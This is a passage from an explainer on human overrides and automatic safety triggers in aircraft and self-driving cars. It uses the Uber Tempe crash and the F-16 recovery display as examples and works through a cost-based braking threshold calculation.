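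People are unreliable triggers for different reasons. An unconscious pilot cannot decide anything, and Uber's operator was not looking. The passengers in the BMW simulator were attentive but wanted to intervene when the car was already stopping safely. An override protects against a faulty system if the person using it understands what the system is doing. The arrowheads in the F-16 show the pilot this before a recovery starts, whereas the alarm in Tempe came too late to help.

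No trigger is always right, so the harm done by a false alarm matters as much as how often false alarms happen. In the first section's example, a missed emergency did 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, which put the threshold for acting at a 1 per cent chance of danger. Suppose the car can brake gradually at first, and that this does a tenth as much harm in a false alarm but still prevents the collision when the danger is real. The threshold then falls to about 0.1 per cent, so the car can start braking on much weaker evidence and use the next few tenths of a second to find out whether it needs to brake fully.
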